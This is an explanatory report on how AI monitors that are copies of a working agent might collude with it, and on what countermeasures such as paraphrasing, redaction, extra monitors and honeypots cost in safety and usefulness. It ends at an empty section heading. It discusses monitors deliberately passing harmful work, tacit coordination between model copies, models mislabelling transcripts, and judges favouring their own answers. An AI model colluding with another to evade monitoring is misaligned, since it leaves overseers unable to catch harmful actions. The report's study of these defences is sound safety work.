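# Measures against collusion between AI agents and AI monitors: what they cost in safety and usefulness

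## Why might an AI monitor collude, and what can be done about it?

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads the actions or text of another AI system and flags what looks harmful. Companies rely on monitors because AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software, take far more steps than people have time to check. The working agent is the agent that does the task. A same-model monitor is a copy of the working agent's model, so the two may share flaws as well as skills.

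Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the company's shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command that would delete them for everyone. A second copy of the same model, acting as the monitor, reads the request and decides whether to allow the command. The monitor should block it, because the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own laptop.

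The incident comes, slightly adapted, from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an engineering account of the company's coding agent. There a model called Sonnet 4.6 approves or blocks the riskier actions, so it is a same-model monitor whenever Sonnet 4.6 also does the work and a close relative when another Claude model does. By August 2026 this kind of approval had become the default on four of the product's plans, at the price of what Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls a small number of extra tokens per tool call. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)

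OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. It works inside a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network, and it needs permission to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's product documentation page *Auto-review*, a second agent answers the permission requests that a person used to answer, and the sandbox's limits stay the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions. The coding agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720, and the coding agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the 7 denials.

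The main reason to use the same model, or a near copy, as both agent and monitor is capability. A monitor has to understand what a command will do and what the user wanted, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both. The most powerful model a developer has is often the one already doing the work. Using a copy also saves the developer from training or buying a second model, since the copy needs only a new prompt. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* that coding agents already review their own proposed changes in ordinary use.

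Having people approve an agent's actions, instead of an AI monitor, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention after seeing many of them. Some Codex users wrote rules that allowed every command beginning with "python".

Having a separate copy of the model make the permission decision removes one source of bad judgement. Developers train a working agent to finish tasks, so it tends to treat a permission check as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether to give permission. But the reviewer has had the same training. If that training has produced a model that will sometimes do harm on purpose, the reviewer may be just as willing to collude, which means deliberately passing work that it recognises as harmful. Trębacz and colleagues do not offer their reviewer as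 a defence against collusion, and warn against treating it as protection from a model that strategically hides its intent.

### Coordinating without a message

Cutting off communication between the two copies may not prevent collusion, because they could coordinate tacitly, which means reaching the same choice without communicating. People are rather good at this.

Suppose two players who cannot talk each pick a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would match about once in a hundred tries. People often pick 1, 50 or 100 instead, because those numbers stand out and each player expects the other to notice that. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called such a choice a focal point.

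A working agent and a monitor that both want to get harmful work through would face a similar problem. The agent gains only if the monitor passes the work, and loses if the monitor flags it. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, what the agent would do in the monitor's position is an unusually good guide to what the monitor will do.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well more than 20 language models play such games. It mainly used 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Each question came with one of three instructions: "pick" (choose whatever you like), "guess" (guess what a partner chose) or "coordinate" (choose the same as a partner who is trying to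 match you). The researchers ran each question 90 times, using three shuffled orders of the answers.

They scored the results with the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from the group made the same choice. With *n* players, *m* options, and $m_j$ players choosing option *j*, it is

$$CI = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose ten players face five options and split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The sum is (30 + 2)/90, or about 0.36. Multiplying this by the number of options gives a normalised index of about 1.8. Random choice would give about 1, and perfect agreement on one of the five options would give 5.

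The normalised scores below are averages over the questions, for prompts with no added hints. Each model column pools several models from one family.

| Task | People | Llama (three 70B models) | Qwen (two 72B models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
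| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' lead over people is largest under "pick", where they aren't asked to match anyone. People's answers vary there because their tastes differ, while models give much the same answer each time. So part of the models' score on the index reflects this similarity rather than any attempt to match a partner.

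When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models still beat people under "pick" and did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but people did clearly better in Nottingham. Restricting the pool to one family raised coordination on every task. According to the paper, people still did better on "guess" and "coordinate" in Nottingham, but the Llama column above does not support this. The finding that models from one family coordinate better therefore seems more reliable than any ranking of models against people. The members of a family were mostly different releases, so the comparison does not cleanly test exact copies, though copies would probably agree at least as well.

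The models failed to coordinate well when the focal point depended on culture or common sense. People trying to coordinate on champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models leaned towards chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.8 they scored when merely picking. Many models chose 1979 from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 because it is the only prime number, a reason that would occur to very few human partners. Adding answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to the human answers lowered the Nottingham "coordinate" score by 0.87. Players with different ideas of what stands out coordinate badly, which is some reason to expect less tacit coordination between an agent and a monitor from a different model family.

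Adding one sentence of instruction could fix much of this. When told to answer as a person from Nottingham would, the models chose Saturday night almost every time on the question about days, and scored 4.74 out of 5. A low score under a plain prompt is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do under a different prompt.

Raising the reasoning effort of two open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, from low to high brought no clear gain and sometimes a loss. At high effort, the larger model often wrote a long rationale and then fell back on the first option in the list. Choosing the first option does not help when the order differs between players, as it could in these tests, but it would work well for two copies reading the same list. Model size mattered more than reasoning effort in a bargaining game where both players lose points whenever they disagree over who should get a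 disc. Human partners' average payoff was 18.8 with the 20B model and 32.0 with the 120B model, while extra reasoning again made no consistent difference.

The result on reasoning comes from two fairly small models and may not carry over to the strongest current ones. If it does, coordination that comes from shared habit may leave no trace in the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers then couldn't catch that coordination by reading the monitor's reasoning.

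But matching answers in a game is very different from colluding as a monitor. In the game, the models are told to match and are rewarded for it, every option is harmless, and nobody is deceived. A colluding monitor would have to recognise that the work is harmful and choose to let it through, despite explicit instructions to flag it. Aharon and colleagues measured none of this. Their experiments make it less plausible that the lack of a communication channel would stop two copies of a model already inclined to collude, but they give no evidence that any model is so inclined.

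### Collusion, leniency and error

When a monitor approves harmful work, the cause is usually a mistake rather than collusion. Claude Code's full checking system let through about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor treated that as consent to overwrite the project's history. These were errors, but an outsider who saw only that the monitor had identified the danger and approved the action anyway might suspect collusion.

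Leniency is an unintended bias that involves no plan. For example, a model may rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues think this effect probably has different causes from deliberate collusion, but they note that the result is similar because the monitor judges its own work too leniently.

Different causes call for different remedies. A more capable monitor should make fewer honest errors, and changing how the developer presents the action may make the monitor less lenient. Neither change gives much protection against a monitor that recognizes a harmful action and deliberately approves it, and greater capability could even make such a monitor more dangerous.

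A count of misses is not enough to tell the causes apart. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) studied harmful behaviour by models from six developers in simulated workplaces. To work out its causes, they looked at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning (with caution, since written reasoning can misstate the real cause), and how its behaviour changed in slightly different versions of the scenario. Some models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, which is close to what a colluding monitor would do. But the researchers tuned their scenarios to find failures, so the cases show that current models can behave this way under some conditions and give little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

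OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of these monitors describe no case of a deployed monitor knowingly passing harmful work. The most direct search for such a case was in Anthropic's own testing, where Claude models grade and monitor other Claude models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged it unlikely that these graders had cooperated with Claude Opus 4.6 to hide evidence of bad aims. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in key settings. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that ignored the graders' scores, because a colluding grader would give the worst transcripts clean scores and so keep them out of any sample chosen by score. The researchers saw few important misses and no warning signs of intentional tampering.

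In an April 2026 update, Anthropic reached the same judgement about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also reported results from a small number of invented scenarios in which a misaligned monitor might overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and none of the monitors behaved worryingly. However, another Claude model did most of the grading, and Anthropic thought the scenarios were probably not very realistic. Together, these results are decent evidence against frequent, clumsy collusion in the settings that people checked by hand, but rare collusion, or collusion by a model that recognised the test, could have gone undetected.

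### Four measures and the price of each

Developers can act against collusion without first establishing whether their monitors would collude. Four measures either hinder collusion or make it easier to detect, but each has drawbacks even if the monitor would never have colluded.

In paraphrasing, a model rewords the working agent's text, keeping its meaning, before the monitor reads it. This can destroy signals carried by the choice of words, and makes it harder for a monitor to recognise (and perhaps favour) its own style. However, the developer pays for an extra model call, each check takes longer, and the rewording may blur a detail the monitor needs to make the right decision.

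Redaction means removing or blanking part of what the monitor would otherwise read. In Claude Code, the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. The system removes the results that the agent's tools return, and it also removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the monitor into a bad decision. Deleting text takes almost no computing power, but the monitor loses evidence. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

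Another measure is to have additional AI monitors, ideally built on different models, check the same work. A colluding agent and monitor would then also have to get harmful work past a monitor with different training. Each additional monitor raises computing costs, and it also raises the number of false alarms if any one monitor can block an action. A second monitor adds little safety if it misses the same cases as the first.

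Planted test cases, also called honeypots, have a known right answer and are mixed in with real work. The developer can count how many harmful ones the monitor approves, and a monitor that cannot tell planted cases from real ones has a reason to flag harmful cases of both kinds. Honeypots mostly take human time, because somebody has to write cases realistic enough to pass for ordinary work, keep them from causing real damage, and investigate whether each failure was an error, leniency or a choice.

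## How are safety and usefulness measured and traded against each other?

A developer deciding whether to paraphrase or redact what a monitor reads needs to compare how well the monitor performs with and without the measure, using actions that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. Suppose the monitor reads 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and produces these counts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
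|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The monitor flags 80 of the 100 harmful actions, so its recall is 80% and its miss rate is 20%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless actions, a false-positive rate of 5%. Of its 575 alerts, 80 point to real harm, or about 14%. That share depends on these rates and on how common harmful actions are.

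Most monitors give each action a suspicion score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a score raises an alert. Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false-positive rate together, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate that goes with it. AUROC avoids the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case gets a higher score, $S^+$, than the score $S^-$ of a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

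$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every harmful action above every harmless one. It does not depend on how rare harm is, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of mistakes in AI models' tool calls, recommends it for comparing models that make mistakes at different rates.

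### Why a good AUROC can hide a bad monitor

AUROC averages a monitor's performance over every threshold, including many that no developer would use. A monitor could score every harmful action above 90% of harmless ones but below the other 10%, which would give it an AUROC of 0.90. A developer who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 5% would have to set the threshold above all the harmful actions, so the monitor would catch none of them. A second monitor might score half the harmful actions above every harmless one but be unable to distinguish the other half from harmless actions. Its AUROC would be only 0.75, but it would catch 52.5% of harmful actions at the same false-positive rate.

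Real monitors can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when false alarms are kept low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. One probe, meant to predict when an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, reached an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. Each task consisted of ten attempts, and with a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5% of tasks, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once. On a different benchmark, of high-stakes user requests, a probe combined with a text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64%. It missed the rest partly because the threshold was cautious, flagging under 1% of harmless requests when 5% was allowed.

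AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall rose from 78% to 81% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Picking the monitor with the highest AUROC can therefore mean picking the worse one. The same approach made results worse when the false-positive limit was 5%, so it does not reliably help.

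Letting a monitor reason before it answers can cause a similar reversal. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, to classify text as safe or unsafe. Reasoning raised its overall accuracy, but at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, it lowered recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. Reasoning had pushed the model's confidence towards the extremes, so its mistakes looked as certain as its correct answers and no threshold could separate them. In one harmless case, the model's estimate that the text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Combining the scores from both modes recovered the advantages of each. The models are small and old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current monitors.

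Recall at one fixed false-positive rate can depend on a handful of cases and vary a lot from test to test. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a version of AUROC that puts false-positive rates on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1% to 10%, to give the low rates more weight.

### Why rare harm makes false alarms expensive

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching rogue agents, includes an AI judge with a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In the benchmark's test set, 8.1% of cases are rogue. At that rate, out of 1,000 cases, the judge would flag about 77 of the 81 rogue ones and about 51 of the 919 harmless ones, so about 60% of its alerts would be correct.

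Harm in ordinary use seems to be much rarer than 8.1%. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months. According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate testing, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. Alert counts are an imperfect measure of harm because they omit whatever the monitor missed. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, the StepShield judge would raise roughly 590 alerts for each correct one, even though its recall, false-positive rate and AUROC would be unchanged.

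False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in a harmless task of ten actions and 64% in one of twenty. Gao points out that two monitors with the same false-positive rate per action can therefore have very different rates per task, depending on whether their errors cluster.

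Deployed monitors need false-positive rates well below 5%. Anthropic tested its monitor for Claude Code on 10,000 real tool calls and found a false-positive rate of 0.4%, according to the website gu-log (2026). Even at that rate, a session of 25 harmless calls has nearly a 10% chance of at least one unnecessary block if the errors are independent. One engineering team's analysis, quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, found denials in roughly 10% of session transcripts, though some of those denials were presumably correct.

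Low false-alarm rates also take many cases to verify. Gao shows that a developer who wants 95% confidence that a threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, because if the true rate were 5%, the chance of no false alarms in 59 cases would be $0.95^{59}$, just under 5%. By the same calculation, a limit of 1% takes 299 cases and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. One of Gao's tests had only 23 such cases, too few to justify any threshold at either 5% or 10%. Past cases also need to resemble future ones. In the hidden-instructions test, thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks.

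### What counts as lost usefulness

Blocked harmless work is the most visible loss, and the false-positive rate measures it directly. A block delays the agent by only a few seconds if it finds another route, but the whole task fails if the agent gives up, so developers also need to measure how many tasks the agent completes with the monitor in place. A good AUROC does not guarantee that the agent will complete more tasks. Gao cites earlier work in which a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 made an agent less successful once the critic was allowed to intervene.

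Monitoring also uses computing power on every action, harmful or not, and the amount varies widely. In a test by Gao, extracting the internal activity that a probe reads added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight. A monitor that is a large language model needs a separate call for every check, and the working agent may have to wait for the answer.

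Human review is often the scarcest resource. In the table of 10,000 actions, the monitor raised 495 false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take a person about 41 hours, compared with less than seven hours for the 80 correct alerts. The developer could skip the review and block everything the monitor flags, but this would shift the burden to users, who would have 495 harmless actions blocked.

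In principle, safety, usefulness and running costs could be combined on a single scale. Gao writes the net value of a monitor at threshold *t* as $bR_1(t) - cR_0(t) - C(t)$, where $R_1$ is the rate of catching harm, $R_0$ is the rate of false alarms, *b* is the value of a catch, *c* is the loss from a false alarm, and *C* is the cost of running the monitor. Almost nobody knows *b* and *c*, and Gao did not measure them. Instead, evaluators usually fix the false-positive rate at a level the developer can tolerate, compare recall, and report computing costs and delay separately.

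### The frontier between safety and usefulness

A design consists of a monitor, the material it reads, its alert threshold, and what happens after an alert. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every relevant measure and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the safety-usefulness frontier, where gaining safety requires giving up usefulness, and vice versa.

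In *StepShield*, the AI judge beat StaticGuard, a monitor that looks for fixed patterns, on both recall and false-positive rate. StaticGuard had a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 78%. But matching patterns takes almost no computing power, while the judge needs a model call. If computing power counts as a measure, the judge no longer strictly dominates StaticGuard, though few developers would choose StaticGuard. Whether a design lies on the frontier therefore depends on which measures the developer includes.

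Claude Code's monitor works in two stages. The first uses little compute and screens every call, then sends suspicious ones to a more careful second stage. According to gu-log's account of Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 1.8% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4% and missed 5.7%, so adding the second stage meant fewer false alarms but more missed attempts. Anthropic chose to use both stages and describes the product as a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails.

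A measure against collusion can change which combinations of safety and usefulness are achievable, and the developer can choose whether the resulting loss falls on safety or usefulness. If redaction makes a monitor less accurate, for example, the developer can keep the old false-positive rate and miss more harm, or keep the old recall and block more harmless work. Comparing recall before and after the change is fair only if the false-positive rate stays the same. Research on controlling untrusted AI has produced cost estimates, including those in *Control Tax* (2025) by Terekhov and colleagues, and finds that cost limits which designs are practical.

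### Can a monitor do better with less information?

Paraphrasing and redaction change what the monitor reads. Neither can help an ideal honest monitor, one that tries to flag harm and makes the best possible use of the evidence. This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s.

Let *s* be the truth about an action, harmful or harmless, and let $\sigma(d \mid s)$ be the probability that the monitor sees text *d* when the truth is *s*. A paraphraser turns *d* into a new text *d′* with probability $\kappa(d,d')$. The monitor then sees *d′* with probability

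$$\sigma'(d' \mid s) = \sum_{d} \kappa(d,d')\,\sigma(d \mid s)$$

The paraphraser works only from the text, so κ does not depend on the truth *s*. Economists call such a change a garbling. A monitor with the original text could paraphrase it and decide from the paraphrase, so losing the original cannot improve its best decision. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states that garbling cannot raise expected utility. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the general result, which holds for every prior belief and every way of weighing misses against false alarms.

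Under the theorem, the loss can be zero, as when a redaction removes only irrelevant text. The theorem does not apply to a rewriting model that has evidence the monitor lacks, such as a log of what the command did. It also often cannot rank two redactions. For example, hiding the agent's explanations and hiding its tools' results remove different information, so neither is a garbling of the other. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that each redaction then does better than the other in some decision problem, so only testing can show which one suits a particular monitor.

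Recent work has put numbers on the ceiling. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor passes. For any monitor that reads a single transcript,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

$P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of harmless and harmful transcripts. TV, their total variation distance, runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap. A monitor's balanced accuracy can be at most (1 + TV)/2. Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of harmful transcripts and 10% of harmless ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.5 and the ceiling is 75%. If redaction removes the sign half the time, it appears in 30% and 5% of transcripts, so TV falls to 0.25 and the ceiling to 62.5%.

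Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, bound the value of one particular kind of evidence. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt *X* with one that also reads the working agent's chain of thought *Z*. If *Y* is the property to detect, such as whether code cheats on its tests, then the gain in accuracy δ satisfies

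$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

The conditional mutual information *I* measures how much the reasoning reveals about *Y* beyond what the prompt already reveals. If *I* is 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), reading the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points to a monitor's accuracy, and an ideal monitor could lose at most that much if the developer hid the reasoning. At 0.5 nats the limit reaches 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. The bound also concerns plain accuracy, which can be high even for a useless monitor when harm is rare. If 1% of cases are harmful, a monitor that passes everything is 99% accurate.

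### Real monitors fall short of the ceiling

Xu measured how far language-model monitors fall short of the best possible score, using a customer-service assistant that sometimes revealed another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of an obviously wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked whether the value suited the question scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. In a further test, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the leaked value could equally have been the customer's own, which no monitor could detect, the same advice left the models at chance, as the theory predicts. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and current ones may well come closer to the best possible score.

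Xu divides a monitor's shortfall into three parts: what nobody could tell from the transcript, what this kind of monitor lacks the background knowledge to tell, and what it could have told but didn't. Changing how the transcript is presented might reduce the last part. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does. Decrypting it adds a great deal for any observer except one with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also examines what limited observers can learn from data that has merely been transformed.

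Deleting text can help in the same way if the text would have misled the monitor. Anwar and colleagues mention monitors distracted by misleading rationalisations, and one coding classifier did better with less text. So it is right to start by assuming, from Blackwell's theorem, that hiding evidence reduces accuracy, but a particular monitor may be an exception.

Anwar and colleagues also give a formal reason for caution about replacing a same-model monitor with a different model. A monitor can err by mispredicting what the agent will do given its reasoning, or by misjudging whether the resulting action is harmful. Using the agent's own model to predict its behaviour entirely removes the first source of error. They expect the second to matter more in current models. If so, a different model that is better at judging harm could still be the better monitor.

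### When ignorance prevents collusion

Blackwell's theorem concerns a decision-maker with fixed aims, so it doesn't cover a strategic monitor, which may use information against the developer. Economists have studied the human version of this problem for decades. It involves a principal (an employer or buyer), an agent who does the work, and sometimes a supervisor who reports on the agent.

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that a principal can suffer from knowing too much. A threat to punish bad results motivates an agent only if the agent believes it, and a well-informed principal may be tempted to renegotiate. Knowing less about the agent makes the principal's threat credible. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) found that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it knows. Both results concern the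 principal's own information, so they support hiding evidence from a monitor only by analogy.

*Collusion and delegation under information control* (Asseyer, 2020) comes closer, because the principal decides what the supervisor learns. In the paper's example, a supplier can make a good at a cost of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and only the supplier knows which. If the good is worth 2.5 to the buyer, the buyer's best offer without a supervisor is 1, for an expected profit of 0.5. An honest supervisor who knew the cost could set the price to match it, raising the expected profit to about 0.67. But the supplier could bribe the supervisor to set a high price, and the expected profit would fall back to 0.5 at best.

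Now suppose the supervisor can tell whether the cost is 2 but can't tell 1 from 3. The buyer lets the supervisor name a price *p*, pays the supervisor 2 − *p* if the supplier accepts, and charges the supervisor 1 if the supplier refuses. A supervisor who knows only that the cost is 1 or 3 offers 1, gaining 1 or losing 1 with equal chance, and breaks even on average. Naming a higher price would reduce the supervisor's own payment by the same amount. The buyer gets the full 0.67 despite the possibility of bribes. A fully informed supervisor would refuse this contract whenever the cost was 3, because the loss would be certain.

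Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020), in *Sweet Lemons*, prove that a principal can also prevent collusion without hiding evidence, even when the supervisor is fully informed, by randomising the payments and telling only the supervisor the result. The supervisor and the agent then cannot agree on a bribe, much as buyers and sellers of used cars fail to trade when only the seller knows the quality. Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, are more cautious. In their model, whether random incentives are worthwhile depends on what the parties already privately know, which the principal cannot observe.

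These models apply only partly to AI monitors. They assume that the supervisor wants money and that collusion requires a bargain, which uncertainty can break. Two copies of an AI model that share an aim would have nothing to bargain over. Redaction might instead remove the cues by which a monitor recognises what the agent wants. The nearest measured effect comes from AI agents that set prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two copies of one model acted as competing sellers. When both could see each other's past prices, they settled near $1.80. When only one could see the other's, the average fell to $1.57, a drop of more than 12%. The experiment used ten runs of a small model and no monitor, so it is weak evidence of how much redaction would raise a colluding monitor's recall.

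### When does a measure pay for itself?

A measure that hides evidence will usually cost some recall if the monitor is honest and may gain some if the monitor colludes. Let *q* be the probability that it colludes. With the false-positive rate fixed, let *L* be the recall the measure loses with an honest monitor and *G* the recall it gains with a colluding one. The expected change in recall is

$$qG - (1-q)L$$

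This is positive when

$$q > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Suppose paraphrasing lowers an honest monitor's recall from 0.80 to 0.70 and raises a colluding monitor's recall from 0.10 to 0.50. The loss *L* is then 0.10, the gain *G* is 0.40, and the break-even chance of collusion is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.40), or 20%. The developer should paraphrase only if the chance of collusion is higher than that.

That break-even point is high, and it depends strongly on how much recall is lost. If paraphrasing lowered an honest monitor's recall by only 0.02, the break-even point would fall to just under 5%. A developer who put the chance of collusion at 1% could justify losing at most about 0.004 of recall. If a measure improves an honest monitor, as removing distracting text sometimes does, and also helps against a colluding one, it raises expected recall whatever *q* is.

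The formula treats every missed case alike, which probably understates the value of precautions, because a colluding monitor might pass the most damaging actions, whereas an honest monitor's misses are scattered. If a developer regards a case missed through collusion as ten times as bad as one missed by mistake, *G* is multiplied by ten, and the break-even point in the example falls from 20% to about 2.4%. Computing costs, delay and human effort raise the break-even point. If the developer would give up *k* of recall to avoid them, the condition becomes $q > (L+k)/(L+G)$.

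Of these quantities, only *L* is easy to measure. Researchers rarely have a good estimate of *q*, and tests that find no collusion give only a rough upper limit. For example, 59 independent trials without collusion would rule out only rates above 5%, and only if the monitor could not tell that it was being tested. Measuring *G* requires a monitor that colludes. Researchers can instruct or train a model to collude, but it may behave differently from one that came to collude by itself. Most published figures on paraphrasing, redaction and extra monitors come from monitors not known to collude, so they measure the loss but not the gain.

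## What does paraphrasing cost?

A developer can paraphrase in two places, with different risks. If a model rewrites only the copy that the monitor reads, the working agent continues from its own original text, but the monitor may miss a detail that the rewrite made unclear. The developer could also rewrite the messages that working agents send each other, to break up any signals between them, but the agents would then have to work from the reworded text and may fail at their tasks.

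Suppose a coding agent writes that it is "removing stale branches that match the pattern, including those on the shared server". A careless paraphrase might come out as "tidying up unused branches". A monitor that reads this has lost its best reason to object, and a second agent that receives it as an instruction no longer knows which branches to delete. (A rewrite that takes out telling remarks on purpose, as in the sanitised transcripts of Terminal Wrench, a collection of coding-agent runs, is really redaction.)

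### Do AI judges favour wording they recognise?

Part of the case for paraphrasing what a monitor reads comes from research on AI judges, models that compare or grade answers. Judges often prefer their own answers to a rival's, which researchers call self-preference. They can also often recognise their own answers without a label. If this recognition causes the preference, disguising who wrote each answer should make judges fairer.

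Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with 2,086 questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test whose passages average about 4,200 words. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to the much larger DeepSeek-V3, each chose one of four options and gave a reason. Each model then read the passage, the question, its own answer and another model's, and judged which answer was better. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and discarded decisions that changed with the order.

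DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of its pairs, though that answer was correct in only 66%. The weaker models, by contrast, underrated themselves. In a separate test, the researchers asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between claiming an answer and preferring it was 0.63. This doesn't show whether claiming an answer leads to preferring it or the reverse, since a judge might claim whichever answer it agrees with.

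To test the cause directly, Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters who compared 500 answers before and after saw no difference in quality. The change made judges worse at recognising their own answers and better at rejecting them when they were wrong. Among four extra judges, Mistral-Small picked the right answer 26.8% of the time before the swap and 33.5% after it when its own answer was wrong, and the other three gained a little over 3 points each. Their ability to recognise their own answers fell by only 1 to 3 points.

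Those figures cover only the cases the judge originally got wrong. The swap could also make a judge switch from a right answer to a wrong one, so the overall change in accuracy matters more.

| Judge | Change in overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.35 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral-Small | −0.26 |
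| Llama-4-Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Six of the nine judges improved, and the average change was about +0.8. But DeepSeek-V3, which had shown some of the strongest self-preference, declined the most. A likely reason is that its own answer was right in about two thirds of its pairs. Reducing its self-preference corrects some mistakes in the other third but also makes some of its correct decisions wrong.

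If paraphrasing only makes a monitor less favourable to the working agent, it achieves no more than lowering the alert threshold, which requires no paraphrasing. Paraphrasing is worthwhile only if it raises recall at the same false-positive rate, and an experiment in which judges choose between two answers can't measure that.

The losses in the table are small enough that paraphrasing could still be worth it. If DeepSeek-V3's loss carried over to a monitor's recall, the break-even chance of collusion would be about 6.5%, using the invented gain of 0.40 from the earlier example. However, the losses in the table come from swapping two words, which is a much lighter change than a full paraphrase.

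### How much of the self-preference is real?

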